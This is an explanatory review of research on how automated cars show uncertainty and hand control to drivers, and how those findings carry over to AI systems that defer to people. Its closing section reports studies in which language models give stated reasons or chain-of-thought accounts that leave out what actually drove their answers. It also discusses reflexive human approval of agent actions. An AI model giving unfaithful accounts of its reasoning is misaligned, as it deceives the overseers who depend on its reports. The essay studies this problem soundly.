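The effect of the number itself is more relevant to drivers. People viewed the car more favourably when it showed 90% confidence than when it showed 20%, even though it braked in exactly the same way. The low figure gave them reason to question the car, and their doubt may have been sensible. Inviting someone to cross while showing 20% confidence is contradictory, and nobody had told the participants whether the figure referred to the detection, their intention to cross or the decision to stop.

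A driver would face the same difficulty, and would also need to know what period the figure covers. Suppose a display reads 99%, meaning the chance that the car will get through the next minute without help. If each minute is independent, the chance of getting through an hour is 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55%. A driver who took 99% to mean that the car was nearly certain to complete an hour-long journey without help would be badly wrong. Colours and bars avoid this false precision, but they don't specify what is uncertain either.

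### Vibration that describes the traffic

Vibration can inform drivers about the driving situation as well as warn them. In *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021), people played the game Fruit Ninja in a simulated Level 4 car, and some of them felt a different vibration pattern for each road or traffic situation. Pandey avoided light and sound partly so that nobody would mistake the patterns for a takeover request, which usually involves several senses.

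People who felt the vibrations answered more questions about the situation correctly, yet looked up less often than those without them. They did about as well at the game as the others and didn't find the vibrations disruptive. This is ideal for comfort, but an uncertainty display is meant to make people look up when the car may be wrong. The patterns described the traffic but not how sure the car was about it, so someone who had learned to rely on them would be poorly prepared if the car misread the scene. Some production cars' seats already vibrate for collision alerts, so any new patterns would also have to be impossible to confuse with those.

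### Displays tuned to the person

Drivers differ in how much detail they want, so one option is to let each person's ratings shape the display. A 2026 study by Colley and colleagues had 74 people rate graphics for a Level 4 car online over three days. The graphics had 16 adjustable features, such as whether to draw predicted paths and how transparent to make them. For some people, an algorithm used their ratings of trust, perceived safety, mental load and appearance to choose each new design, for up to 20 rounds on the first day.

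People whose displays the algorithm kept adjusting on the second and third days gave better ratings on every measure than people who kept their first design. Most of the six starting conditions were split into two groups, with only about seven people in each group, so the study provides little evidence about which starting point is best.

The larger problem is that the algorithm searches for designs that raise trust, and the easiest way to do that may be to hide the car's uncertainty. Drivers would be pleased with a display that left out every worrying colour, but they would be badly informed. A safer version would reward designs that lower trust when the car is likely to fail, which would require data on how the car actually performed as well as how people felt.

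### Detail against glances

The table compares the forms by what they can tell the driver and what they ask of the eyes.

| Form | Detail | Does it show the source of doubt? | Demand on the eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat on the instrument panel | Four levels for the whole car | No | Repeated checks |
| Light strip and seat vibration | Four levels for the whole car | No | Very little, if the strip is near the driver's task |
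| Music pitch | Three levels for the whole car | No | None |
| Separate symbols on the panel | A level for each function | The function, but not the cause | Repeated checks, with more to read |
| Coloured paths on the road | A level for each path | Yes, the vehicle concerned | A look through the windscreen |
| Percentage | Up to 101 values | No | A direct look |

Drivers have to look directly at a display to learn what is wrong, because signals they can notice without looking can't show it. A car could use both, with a light or sound to make the driver look up and then a few words or a coloured path to show where to look. Kunze suggests adding words on the instrument panel or a head-up display to back up the light strip.

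*Adding visual contextual information to continuous sonification feedback about low-reliability situations*, a follow-up to the music experiment, tested such a combination. While the pitch signalled low reliability, a visual message explained the possible cause or recommended how to prepare for a takeover. Drivers' decisions about taking over varied with the situation, including whether there was a hazard and whether there was any visible cue to the trouble. This fits the idea that an explanation matters most when the driver can't see the cause.

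## Failures that the car does not detect

A car can give a reason or show rising uncertainty only if its software detects that something may be wrong. If the camera misses a pedestrian and the software plans to drive on, the car issues no takeover request, and the driver must spot the danger unaided. Researchers call this a silent failure. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites two fatal crashes in which such errors went uncorrected, one between a Tesla and a lorry in Florida in 2016 and one involving an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018.

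### Right or wrong, confident or unsure

In the table, the automation is "right" if the car would get through safely without anyone intervening.

| The automation is | What the car does | What the driver learns |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | Drives on safely | Correctly, that all is well |
| Right but unsure | Shows high uncertainty or requests an unnecessary takeover | That there may be trouble, when there is none |
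| Wrong and unsure | Shows high uncertainty or requests a takeover | That there may be trouble, and possibly the reason |
| Wrong but confident | Drives on towards the hazard | Nothing, or that all is well |

Telling drivers the reason for a takeover request can't help when the automation is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low, because the car does not request a takeover. When the car does request one, the reason covers only what the software has detected.

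An uncertainty display can sometimes help when a reason can't, because it can show a drop in confidence too small to trigger a takeover request. Suppose the car requests a takeover when its confidence falls below 60%, and its confidence drops from 98% to 75% just before it misreads a junction. The car issues no request, but the driver can see the drop on the display. If confidence stays at 98%, the display shows no sign of trouble. This is likely when the software misses an object entirely, because a missed object has no confidence score.

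It can be hard to tell from a crash whether the car had detected that it was having difficulty. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a US investigation into nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which drivers were using Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog or dust. The investigators are also examining a 2024 change that turned the system's degraded-performance alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. A more noticeable alert could have helped only in crashes where the car had detected that its cameras were impaired.

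### When a display makes the driver look away

If an uncertainty display shows low uncertainty before a failure that the car does not detect, it gives the driver no warning. It can also lead a driver who would otherwise have looked up to keep watching a film.

Whether the uncertainty display still helps overall depends on how many failures the car does not detect. Suppose a car would fail 20 times in a year, and its driver looks at the road 30% of the time, at random. Assume a driver who is looking always catches the failure. Now suppose the same driver has the display, and looks up whenever it shows doubt and at no other time.

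| Car | Failures with doubt shown | Silent failures | Caught without the display | Caught with the display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually unsure before it fails | 15 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Usually confident before it fails | 5 | 15 | 6 | 5 |

Under these assumptions, the display does harm if the share of failures that are silent is greater than the share of time the driver would otherwise have spent looking away, which is 70% here. Attentive drivers therefore have the most to lose. A driver who would have watched the road 90% of the time is worse off with the display if more than 10% of failures are silent.

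Few drivers would rely on a display so completely, but the drivers in Helldin's study looked away from the road more when they had one. The experiments described earlier used accurate displays, so they can't show how large the effect of false reassurance is. To measure it, researchers would need to include failures that occur while the display shows high confidence, and compare how drivers respond with and without the display.

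### Showing what the car detects and plans

A car can show the driver what it has detected and its planned path, instead of estimating its own uncertainty. The driver can then compare the display with the road and notice errors the software has not registered, such as a pedestrian with no box around them or a planned path that runs through a pedestrian.

The two kinds of overlay reveal different errors.

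| Error | Boxes around detected objects | Planned path |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses a pedestrian in the car's way | The pedestrian has no box | The path runs through the pedestrian |
| It detects the pedestrian but plans badly | Everything looks normal | The path runs through the pedestrian |
| It misses a pedestrian who is about to step out | The pedestrian has no box | The path looks normal until they step out |
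| The steering does not follow the plan | Everything looks normal | The path looks normal until the car leaves it |

A missing box can warn the driver earlier than the path can, but the driver has to notice that it is missing, and the other boxes may draw attention away from the gap. A path line that runs through a person is easier to see, but it may appear only when little time is left.

### Six silent failures for each driver

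Wang and colleagues tested both overlays with 48 drivers aged 23 to 42, who supervised a partially automated car on a city route in a moving simulator. After one silent failure during practice, each driver faced six more. Three involved hazards in plain view, such as roadworks or a pedestrian crossing against a red light. The other three involved hazards that were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. Drivers could see either the hazard or a clue to it for 8 to 15 seconds.

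Twelve drivers saw boxes around detected objects, 12 saw the planned path, 12 saw both and 12 saw neither. Half of each group drove by day and half by night. The boxes were yellow for signs and traffic lights, blue for pedestrians, and red for vehicles and obstacles. The path was a green line extending 3 to 5 seconds ahead, with a shaded area showing the margin for braking and steering. During a failure, the expected box was missing from the box overlay, and the line in the path overlay ran into the hazard.

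After each event, drivers rated their situation awareness on a scale up to 7 and also rated their trust. The trust ratings ranged from 0 to 91 and averaged 46. The table compares each overlay with no overlay.

| Overlay | Self-rated situation awareness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.61 points higher | No significant difference |
| Planned path | No significant difference | 15.5 points higher |
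| Both | No significant difference | 20.8 points higher |

Drivers with both overlays also rated their awareness 0.45 points lower than drivers with only the boxes did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the combination gave them too much to look at, which is plausible on a busy city street.

Drivers intervened in 186 (85%) of the 218 events in the results, and the type of overlay made no significant difference. But the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the overlays, so a useful improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

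The criterion for a successful takeover was also lenient. The simulation paused as soon as a driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake by more than 10%, then skipped ahead as if the driver had avoided the hazard. On average, drivers took over with 1.1 seconds to spare. At 50 km/h, stopping in the distance left would require braking at 6.3 m/s², which is hard braking but possible on a dry road. With half a second left, it would require 13.9 m/s², far beyond what an ordinary car can do, so some recorded successes might have ended in a collision.

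Hazard visibility and time of day had clearer effects than the overlays. Drivers had about 1.1 seconds more to spare when the hazard was in plain view than when something hid it at first, and about 0.6 seconds less at night than by day. They also intervened less often at night. Wang and colleagues report that drivers rated their own awareness 0.25 points lower at night, yet describe them as more aware and less trusting in the dark, and call this a vigilance effect.

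### An indirect benefit through awareness

Wang and colleagues nevertheless infer that all three overlays helped drivers intervene by making them more aware of the situation. Their statistical model splits an overlay's effect into an indirect part, which works through awareness, and a direct part, which covers everything else. The indirect part is the overlay's effect on awareness multiplied by the relationship between awareness and success. For the boxes, this is 0.840 × 0.512, or 0.43 on the model's scale.

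| Overlay | Indirect effect through awareness | Direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.33 | −0.34 | −0.01 |
| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

All three indirect effects were statistically significant, and none of the direct effects were. For the planned path, however, the direct and indirect estimates cancel out. The direct effect is too imprecise to show that the path did any harm. The model provides no evidence that the path helped overall, while the evidence for the boxes is stronger.

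Even for the boxes, the argument depends on awareness having caused the successful takeovers. The experimenters could assign only the overlays, not awareness, and drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew whether they had intervened. Someone who has just braked for a pedestrian will naturally report having been aware of the situation, so success may have raised the ratings. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that knowing the outcome can influence the ratings. A better test would be to pause the simulation before the hazard became critical and ask drivers what the car had missed.

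Real overlays would also be harder to interpret. The experimenters added theirs to recorded drives and chose which boxes to leave out. A working detector sometimes drops a box for a moment even though the car is still tracking the object, as in the flickering overlays that made some of Jansen and colleagues' viewers anxious. A driver would have perhaps a second or two to judge which missing boxes matter.

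### The planned path on the windscreen

An earlier experiment gave more support for showing drivers the car's planned path. Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023), in *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield*, studied how drivers who could see this path responded to silent failures. According to Wang and colleagues, the projected path improved drivers' takeover responses. *Walking the Line*, which seems to come from an early stage of the same project, describes a simulator experiment in which people monitored an automated car with or without its planned route in view.

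Wang and colleagues describe the hazards in earlier work of this kind as relatively simple, which could explain why their own results are less clear. A line that runs into an obstacle stands out on an open road, but in a city the line regularly passes close to parked cars and people on the pavement, and it may point at a car that will have moved away by the time the driver gets there. The small groups in the later experiment could also explain the difference.

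### Trust in a car that has just failed

The trust results are awkward because drivers gave their ratings just after the car had failed to respond to a hazard. The car failed in the same six situations whichever overlay the driver saw, so better driving can't explain the extra 16 to 21 points of trust.

Whether the higher trust ratings were reasonable depends on what drivers meant by them. If they expected the car to avoid the next pedestrian, they were wrong to trust it more. But they might have trusted it more because they could now see its errors in time to correct them. That would be justified only if the overlay helped drivers intervene, and the takeover results don't establish this for the path or the combined overlay.

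Wang and colleagues present the increase as an advantage of showing the car's intentions. An experimenter could test this by asking drivers separately how likely the car is to miss the next hazard and how likely they are to notice if it does. With a good overlay, drivers' estimates of how often the car misses hazards should stay close to its true failure rate, and their confidence that they would notice a miss should rise only as much as their performance improves.

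Some researchers use overlays to discourage drivers from intervening. *The effect of AR HUD on enhancing the driver's trust* describes a simulator experiment with eight people in a partially automated car that met a motorcycle at a junction without traffic lights. The experiment tested which display made drivers more confident about letting the car continue. That confidence is useful if the car is about to avoid the motorcycle, because an unnecessary takeover can itself cause an accident. It could be fatal if the car has misjudged the motorcycle. A display suited to both cases would have to make drivers more willing to let the car continue when its plan is good and quicker to intervene when its plan is bad.

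### Back to watching the road

Overlays of this kind help only a driver who is watching the road and checking what the car does. Drivers using partial automation must watch the road anyway, so this adds no new duty. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman argues that safety at this level depends mainly on making sure the human supervisor can intervene effectively, and that this is harder than it sounds.

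Experiments on silent failures support him. Louw, Kuo and Romano (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, studied drivers whose car's lane keeping failed without warning. Wang and colleagues report that drivers doing another task responded more slowly and left their lane more often. A task that leaves the eyes free can also slow drivers. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020), Mole and colleagues varied how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing, and found that drivers took over more slowly when they also had to listen for particular letters.

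Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025), in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better During a Level-2 Silent Failure?*, found that drivers with their hands on the wheel took an average of 3.7 seconds to start steering after a silent failure, compared with 8.5 seconds for those with their hands off it. At 100 km/h, a car travels 133 metres in the extra 4.8 seconds. All the drivers with their hands on the wheel responded before the car crossed the lane boundary.

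Outside the laboratory, some drivers stop supervising altogether, and an overlay cannot help those who fall asleep. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that a US lawmaker called on the road safety agency to address misuse of Tesla's driver assistance systems.

Checking an overlay is also tedious when the car rarely misses anything. If it correctly marked 1,000 objects an hour and missed a dangerous one every 100 hours, the driver would see 100,000 correct boxes for every dangerous object left unmarked. The drivers in Wang and colleagues' study had far more reason to keep checking, because they faced a failure roughly every five minutes.

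*Task-Based AR-HUD in Autonomous Driving* proposes keeping drivers involved by turning parts of the planned path into small tasks, such as approving the car's next manoeuvre. The tasks are meant to take little effort and leave drivers relaxed. Unlike a passive overlay, they would require a response. But a driver who has approved hundreds of good manoeuvres may approve the next one out of habit, and each request would interrupt whatever else they were doing.

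The objection to constant monitoring is much harder to answer for conditional automation, because the driver is allowed to watch a film. A car that relies on the driver to notice missing boxes requires the supervision that Level 3 is supposed to make unnecessary. An overlay could still be useful once the car has requested a takeover and the driver has looked up. If the car hands over control at roadworks, for example, boxes around the cones but not around a worker would warn the driver not to rely on what the car detects. This use requires no monitoring beforehand, but it doesn't help with failures that never trigger a request.

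Manufacturers of Level 3 cars therefore have to catch those failures without the driver's help. One way is to compare sensors that work on different principles. If the camera misses a lorry but the radar detects it, the car can respond to the disagreement by slowing down or by requesting a takeover with "sensors disagree" as the reason. The comparison fails when both sensors miss the lorry, or when the software dismisses the radar signal as a reflection from a bridge.

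## What this means for AI systems that defer to people

An AI system defers when it passes a case or an action to a person, as a car does when it asks the driver to take over because its camera and radar disagree. Software that reads X-rays, sorts photographs or writes code can defer too, and its designers also have to decide what to tell the person at the handover and how to show uncertainty the rest of the time. Researchers have tested only some of the lessons from driving in these other settings.

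### Three ways to defer

A classifier is software that assigns each case to a category, such as "animal" or "no animal". The simplest way for it to defer is to hand a case to a person whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. This rule doesn't account for how well the person would do, and they may find the same case even harder.

Learning to defer takes the person into account. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the approach to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and to Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, who treated predicting and deferring as a single problem. In simplified form, the rule is:

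**Defer if: person's chance of being right − cost of asking > model's chance of being right**

In an invented example, a model and a doctor can both read three X-rays, and the hospital counts the doctor's time as worth 5 percentage points of accuracy.

| X-ray | Model's chance | Doctor's chance | Abstain below 80% | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred image | 60% | 55% | Doctor decides | Model decides |
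| Old fracture | 85% | 97% | Model decides | Doctor decides |
| Rare disease | 60% | 90% | Doctor decides | Doctor decides |

Both rules send two of the three X-rays to the doctor, but the expected accuracy is 76.7% with the threshold and 82.3% with learning to defer. Learning to defer is difficult because the software has to estimate the doctor's chance of being right in advance. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, which trains a model of human error alongside the classifier.

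An AI agent does tasks by running code, sending messages or using other tools, and it defers by stopping to ask. It should ask when guessing would, on average, do more harm than interrupting the user. Suppose an agent is 90% sure which of two databases its user wants it to change, a mistake would take an hour to undo, and answering a question would take the user 3 minutes. Guessing would lose an average of 0.10 × 60, or 6 minutes, so the agent should ask. If it were 97% sure, guessing would lose an average of 1.8 minutes, so it should carry on.

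### Which driving findings have a counterpart

"Tested" in the table means that researchers have measured the effect outside driving, and "inferred" means that the lesson rests on the analogy.

| Finding or proposal from driving | Counterpart | Evidence outside driving |
|---|---|---|
| A plain alert can help by itself | Telling people that the AI deferred | Tested, with mixed results |
| Knowing the cause can improve the choice | Giving the reason for a deferral | Tested with drones, otherwise inferred |
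| Trust can follow displayed uncertainty | "I am not sure" in a chatbot's answer | Tested |
| People can feel informed without knowing more | Questions that a chatbot asks before it answers | Tested |
| Early notice works better than late notice | Asking before the work starts | Tested for the agent's results, inferred for the person's decisions |
| People may stop responding to frequent signals | Repeated requests for approval | Tested |
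| A question can change the readiness it is meant to measure | Asking users whether they have checked something | Inferred |
| The reason should come from whatever triggered the request | Reasons that a language model composes | Inferred |

### Telling people that the AI has deferred

Deferral rules usually assume that people decide as well after a deferral as they would alone. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Their software scored how likely each photograph was to contain an animal, and deferred to a person when the score was within a certain range. They chose the range to make people and software together as accurate as possible while deferring about 1% of the photographs. By their estimate, a person would then spend at most about 3 hours on a month's photographs,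 instead of 302.

In the study, 198 people each judged 80 photographs that the software had deferred, 20 with each of four messages. The two approximate figures in the table follow from averages in the paper.

| Message | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI deferred, with its prediction | About 59% |
| No message | 58.4% |
| The AI's prediction only | About 56.5% |

People did better when they were told that the AI had deferred, but seeing its prediction made them do worse. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the deferral as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. The researchers didn't measure how long people looked, so this is a guess. If it's right, telling people about the deferral is similar to a plain takeover request.

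The harm from predictions depends on how often they are wrong. A correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points compared with no message, and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. The researchers chose photographs so that the software was right on half of them, so predictions lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on average. The software was right on 57.7% of the full set of deferred photographs, which would shrink the loss to 0.7 points. Showing the prediction would help if the software were right more than about 63% of the time. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other data, tasks and levels of expertise.

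Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a drawback in a study of 259 clinicians. Each clinician treated nine fictionalised versions of real patients who were short of breath. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination, and the AI scored each condition separately. One group of clinicians saw "the model defers to you" in place of the AI's wrong scores, but still saw its other scores. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's score was wrong or the software would have withheld it.

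| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's score | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong scores brought unneeded treatments back to the usual level, but clinicians still missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken the deferral to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Drivers could make a similar mistake with an overlay that marks only some hazards.

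Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests people can learn what a deferral means, but the researchers did not test the difference for significance, and the experienced group also included more physicians. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the overall rise.

Both experiments tested telling people that the AI had deferred, but not telling them why. A reason such as "Animal may be hidden in tall grass" or "X-ray too blurred to assess the heart" might help people know where to look, as the spoken cause did for the drone operators, but for classifiers this benefit is still an inference.

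### A lopsided pile of cases

A person who receives only the AI's difficult cases sees an unusual mix of cases. Pesenti and colleagues trained software on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the software deferred about 10% of all cases, these included 38% to 48% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung, depending on the deferral rule.

They then asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred photographs of galaxies as smooth or not. When half of the galaxies were smooth, people classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When nine in ten were smooth, this fell to 62%. The researchers think people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer.

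They support this by showing that, in the lopsided groups, people who changed their answer after a long run were more often wrong. That pattern would arise anyway, because a long run usually consists of the common answer, and switching from it to the rare one is usually a mistake. The drop from 72% to 62% is better evidence. It means a deferral rule can change the human accuracy it relies on, so the doctor's 97% accuracy in the earlier example might fall after a week of old fractures.

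Pesenti and colleagues propose telling people that the mix may be uneven, but did not test this. Carmakers have a similar reason to tell drivers how common each cause of a takeover is, because a driver who expects mostly false alarms may respond badly to a real obstacle.

### What people conclude from silence

An AI that abstains when it is unsure should earn more trust in the answers it does give, but *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found no sign that users took a chatbot's refusals as evidence that it was more careful about when to answer. The study also compared refusals with and without an explanation, using measures of users' satisfaction and opinions of the system, which don't show whether users then made better decisions.

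Whenever a deployed assistant for policy and development research lacks the evidence to answer, it briefly explains why and suggests where to go next. According to *Learning from AVA* (2026), some users still saw this as a limitation rather than well-judged caution. One wanted it to use partly relevant results to help people narrow their question. In the driving experiments, too, people often gained more from learning what they now had to do than from learning only the cause.

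*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) measured how an AI's abstaining affects people's acceptance of its later advice. In the study, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, choosing an option each time before the AI responded. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. It advised everyone on the last two.

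| People's view of their own financial skill | Followed advice from an AI that always advised | Followed advice from an AI that sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among less confident people could be due to chance, but the two groups responded differently to abstention. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that confident people find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgement, so they become more receptive when an AI sometimes abstains. But where one AI abstained, the other recommended an alternative even to people who had already chosen well, and this may instead have made confident people less receptive to the second AI.

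The group whose AI abstained had also heard that it would give advice when its input seemed beneficial, but the researchers chose at random when it stayed silent. People became more receptive to a system that came with a false explanation, which is a reason not to judge explanations by how much acceptance they produce.

### "I am not sure"

A language model can state its uncertainty in words, which is the nearest counterpart to an uncertainty display. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the probability a model assigns to its answer, which users don't normally see, with people's estimates of how likely the answer is to be correct. The 301 participants made these estimates after reading the models' answers and explanations.

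People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated how accurate the answers were, and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one about 75 to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only about 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

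Wording had a large effect on how confident people were in an answer. They were least confident when it began "I am not sure", more confident when it began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it began "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised confidence, but they did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. This is a reason to keep messages short even when the reader, unlike a driver taking back control, is not in a hurry.

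Steyvers and colleagues then simulated wording that always matched the model's internal probability, by keeping only the judgements where it happened to match. In this simulation, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But people did not answer more questions correctly themselves, because knowing when to doubt a system helps only if the person has a better source of answers. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

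Language models' answers may not show when they are uncertain. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that models rarely expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When researchers prompted them to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. People relied heavily on both plain answers and answers worded with certainty, which suggests that they treat a plain answer as a confident one. Current models are much more capable, so the 47% figure is out of date, but the way people read plain answers is less likely to have changed.

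Other research also suggests that wording matters. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which expressing uncertainty in the first person, such as "I'm not sure", reduced overreliance on answers to factual questions.

With practice, people can also correct for a system whose stated confidence is consistently too high or too low, as Li and Steyvers (2026) showed in *Learning to Trust*. Their model of this learning combines a person's baseline trust with how strongly that trust responds to the stated confidence. The second is close to what Lee and See call resolution. But practice helps only if people find out when the system was wrong, and someone who takes financial advice may not find out for years.

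### How often agents ask, and what about

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stops to ask its users something. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Another Claude model sorted the reasons for stopping. The most common were:

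- to offer a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to ask for missing passwords or access (12%)
- to get approval before acting (11%)

Asking more questions on harder tasks is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the agent asked at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges this and notes that some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

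Tests with known answers are less encouraging. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), agents completed 75 to 89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24% when some was missing and they had to decide whether to ask for it. Further training improved one model's judgement about when to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that programming agents often miss necessary questions when they decide for themselves whether to ask, while a method that asks whenever several draft programs behave differently produces many unnecessary ones. Carmakers face the same trade-off between missed requests and false alarms.

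A model's judgements about when to ask are also a poor guide to its behaviour. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested models on 156 scenarios and found that every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out the task than when judging a proposed action. A carmaker would have the same problem if it tested its takeover rule only on recorded scenes and not while the car was driving.

Timing matters for agents too. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), programming agents either asked all their questions before writing any code or could keep asking as they went. With one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when the agent asked everything first, and 7 only when it could keep asking. With the other, the figures were 29 and 3. Asking early seems to have helped because the agents had trouble working late answers into existing code, whereas early notice helps drivers by giving them time to get ready.

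### Users who check less after answering

Questions also affect the people who answer them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or a flat. For half of them, a chatbot asked two questions about their preferences before it recommended anything. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke one of their stated requirements, for instance by arranging installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

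| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they didn't trust the chatbot more in general. Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable, because the recommendations now matched their preferences. But that can't easily explain why people pointed out the broken requirement in only 23% of cases when the chatbot had asked about that topic, compared with 37% when it hadn't. They seem to have assumed that the chatbot had dealt properly with anything it asked about.

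A good question from an agent can improve the work while making the user less likely to catch the remaining errors. This is the clearest parallel to the false reassurance that a display can give drivers, and it complicates the case for agents that ask more questions.

### Approval out of habit

Many agents ask permission before each risky step, so their users get far more requests than a driver ever would. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone is weak evidence that users are inattentive, because a perfectly attentive user would approve just as many if 97% of the commands were harmless.

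A test with dangerous commands is more informative. The software company Hyrax reports that human testers in Anthropic's test caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, with no decline. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was using the comparison to justify letting the classifier replace most manual approval. However, the driving research would predict the testers' decline if approval requests act like an alarm that almost never matters.

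Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Hyrax concludes that people read plans carefully and approve single steps by reflex. Plans also give users more to disagree with, so the gap overstates the difference in attention. Even so, the gap supports asking users for one decision about a whole plan instead of 50 about its steps.

Experienced users seem to move in that direction on their own. Anthropic's earlier study found that new users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had shifted from approving each step to supervising the agent, which works only while they are watching it.

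### When asking changes the answer

Cars may soon also ask drivers questions. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) considers a driver who is watching a film as the car nears roadworks. The car tells the driver to stop the film and check the road. The driver looks up and answers "I'm ready", but might not have looked up without the prompt. The reply might mean that the driver understands the scene, trusts the car or just wants to cooperate.

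The question changes the behaviour the car measures. For example, software might learn from drivers who look at a blocked lane unprompted that drivers who look usually take over well. The same glance may be much weaker evidence when the driver is following an instruction. Feng points out that the software may need new training, or only an adjustment, depending on how much the questions change the pattern. Finding out requires testing it with the new questions as well as with new drivers.

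Asking "Can you see which lane is open?" would test understanding better than asking "Are you ready?", but it takes time. At 150 words a minute, the question takes 2.8 seconds and the answer "the left one" takes 1.2, which together use 4 seconds of a 7-second time budget. Feng argues that a question is worth asking only if the answer is likely to improve the decision enough to justify the time and attention it takes. The car also has to remain safe while it waits, and it needs a fallback in case the driver says nothing.

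Feng's paper analyzes earlier research rather than reporting a new experiment, so its warning still needs testing in cars and elsewhere. The warning plausibly applies to an agent that asks "Have you checked the backup?" before deleting files. A user who replies "yes" may have checked, may intend to, or may only want the agent to continue. A question about the date of the latest backup would be harder to answer by reflex.

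### Whether the stated reason is the real one

When a car hands over control because a fixed condition has failed, it can report that condition as the reason. A language model generates its reason as text, which may not describe what caused the decision. For example, an agent might report that it stopped because a request was ambiguous, when the actual trigger was a single alarming word in a file.

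Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects the actual cause. Many models write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) treats this reasoning as faithful only if the steps affect the answer and include every factor that was critical to it. A true reason can therefore still mislead if it leaves out a critical factor.

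In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account should mention the hint. According to a review in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study found that reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. These models are still more faithful than models that don't reason step by step.

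Researchers still disagree about how bad this is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites research suggesting that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete because of limited computation, rather than false. The distinction matters less to someone who has to act on the explanation, like the driver who is told about the rain but not the worn lane markings.

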